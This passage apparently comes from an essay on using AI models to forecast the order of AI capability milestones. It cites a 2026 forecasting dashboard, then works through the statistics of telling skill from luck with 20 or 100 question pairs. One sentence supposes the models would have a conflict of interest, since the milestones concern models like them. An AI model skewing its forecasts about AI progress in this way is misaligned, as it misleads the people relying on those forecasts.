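AI models could answer far more questions than a human panel would tolerate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard on which four leading models forecast catastrophes for many time periods and levels of severity, with some forecasts conditional on how capable AI becomes. By July 2026, a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Models could give a probability for each of the 120 orders in each column every week, and the scorer could see how those probabilities changed after each new release. However, the models would have something like a conflict of interest, because the milestones are about models like them. Four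 models trained on much the same text also probably share many errors.

Adding forecasters would not add outcomes, and 20 pairs are still few. A forecaster who names the right capability 65% of the time in the long run would have only a 25% chance of getting 15 or more of the 20 right, even if all the pairs were settled and independent. Guessers would do that well 2% of the time. With 100 independent pairs, the same forecaster would have about an 83% chance of passing a test that guessers pass equally rarely. Ten questions in each column that share five milestones provide much less evidence than 100 independent pairs, so organisers would need to run several rounds with new near milestones before they could distinguish skill at forecasting order from luck.
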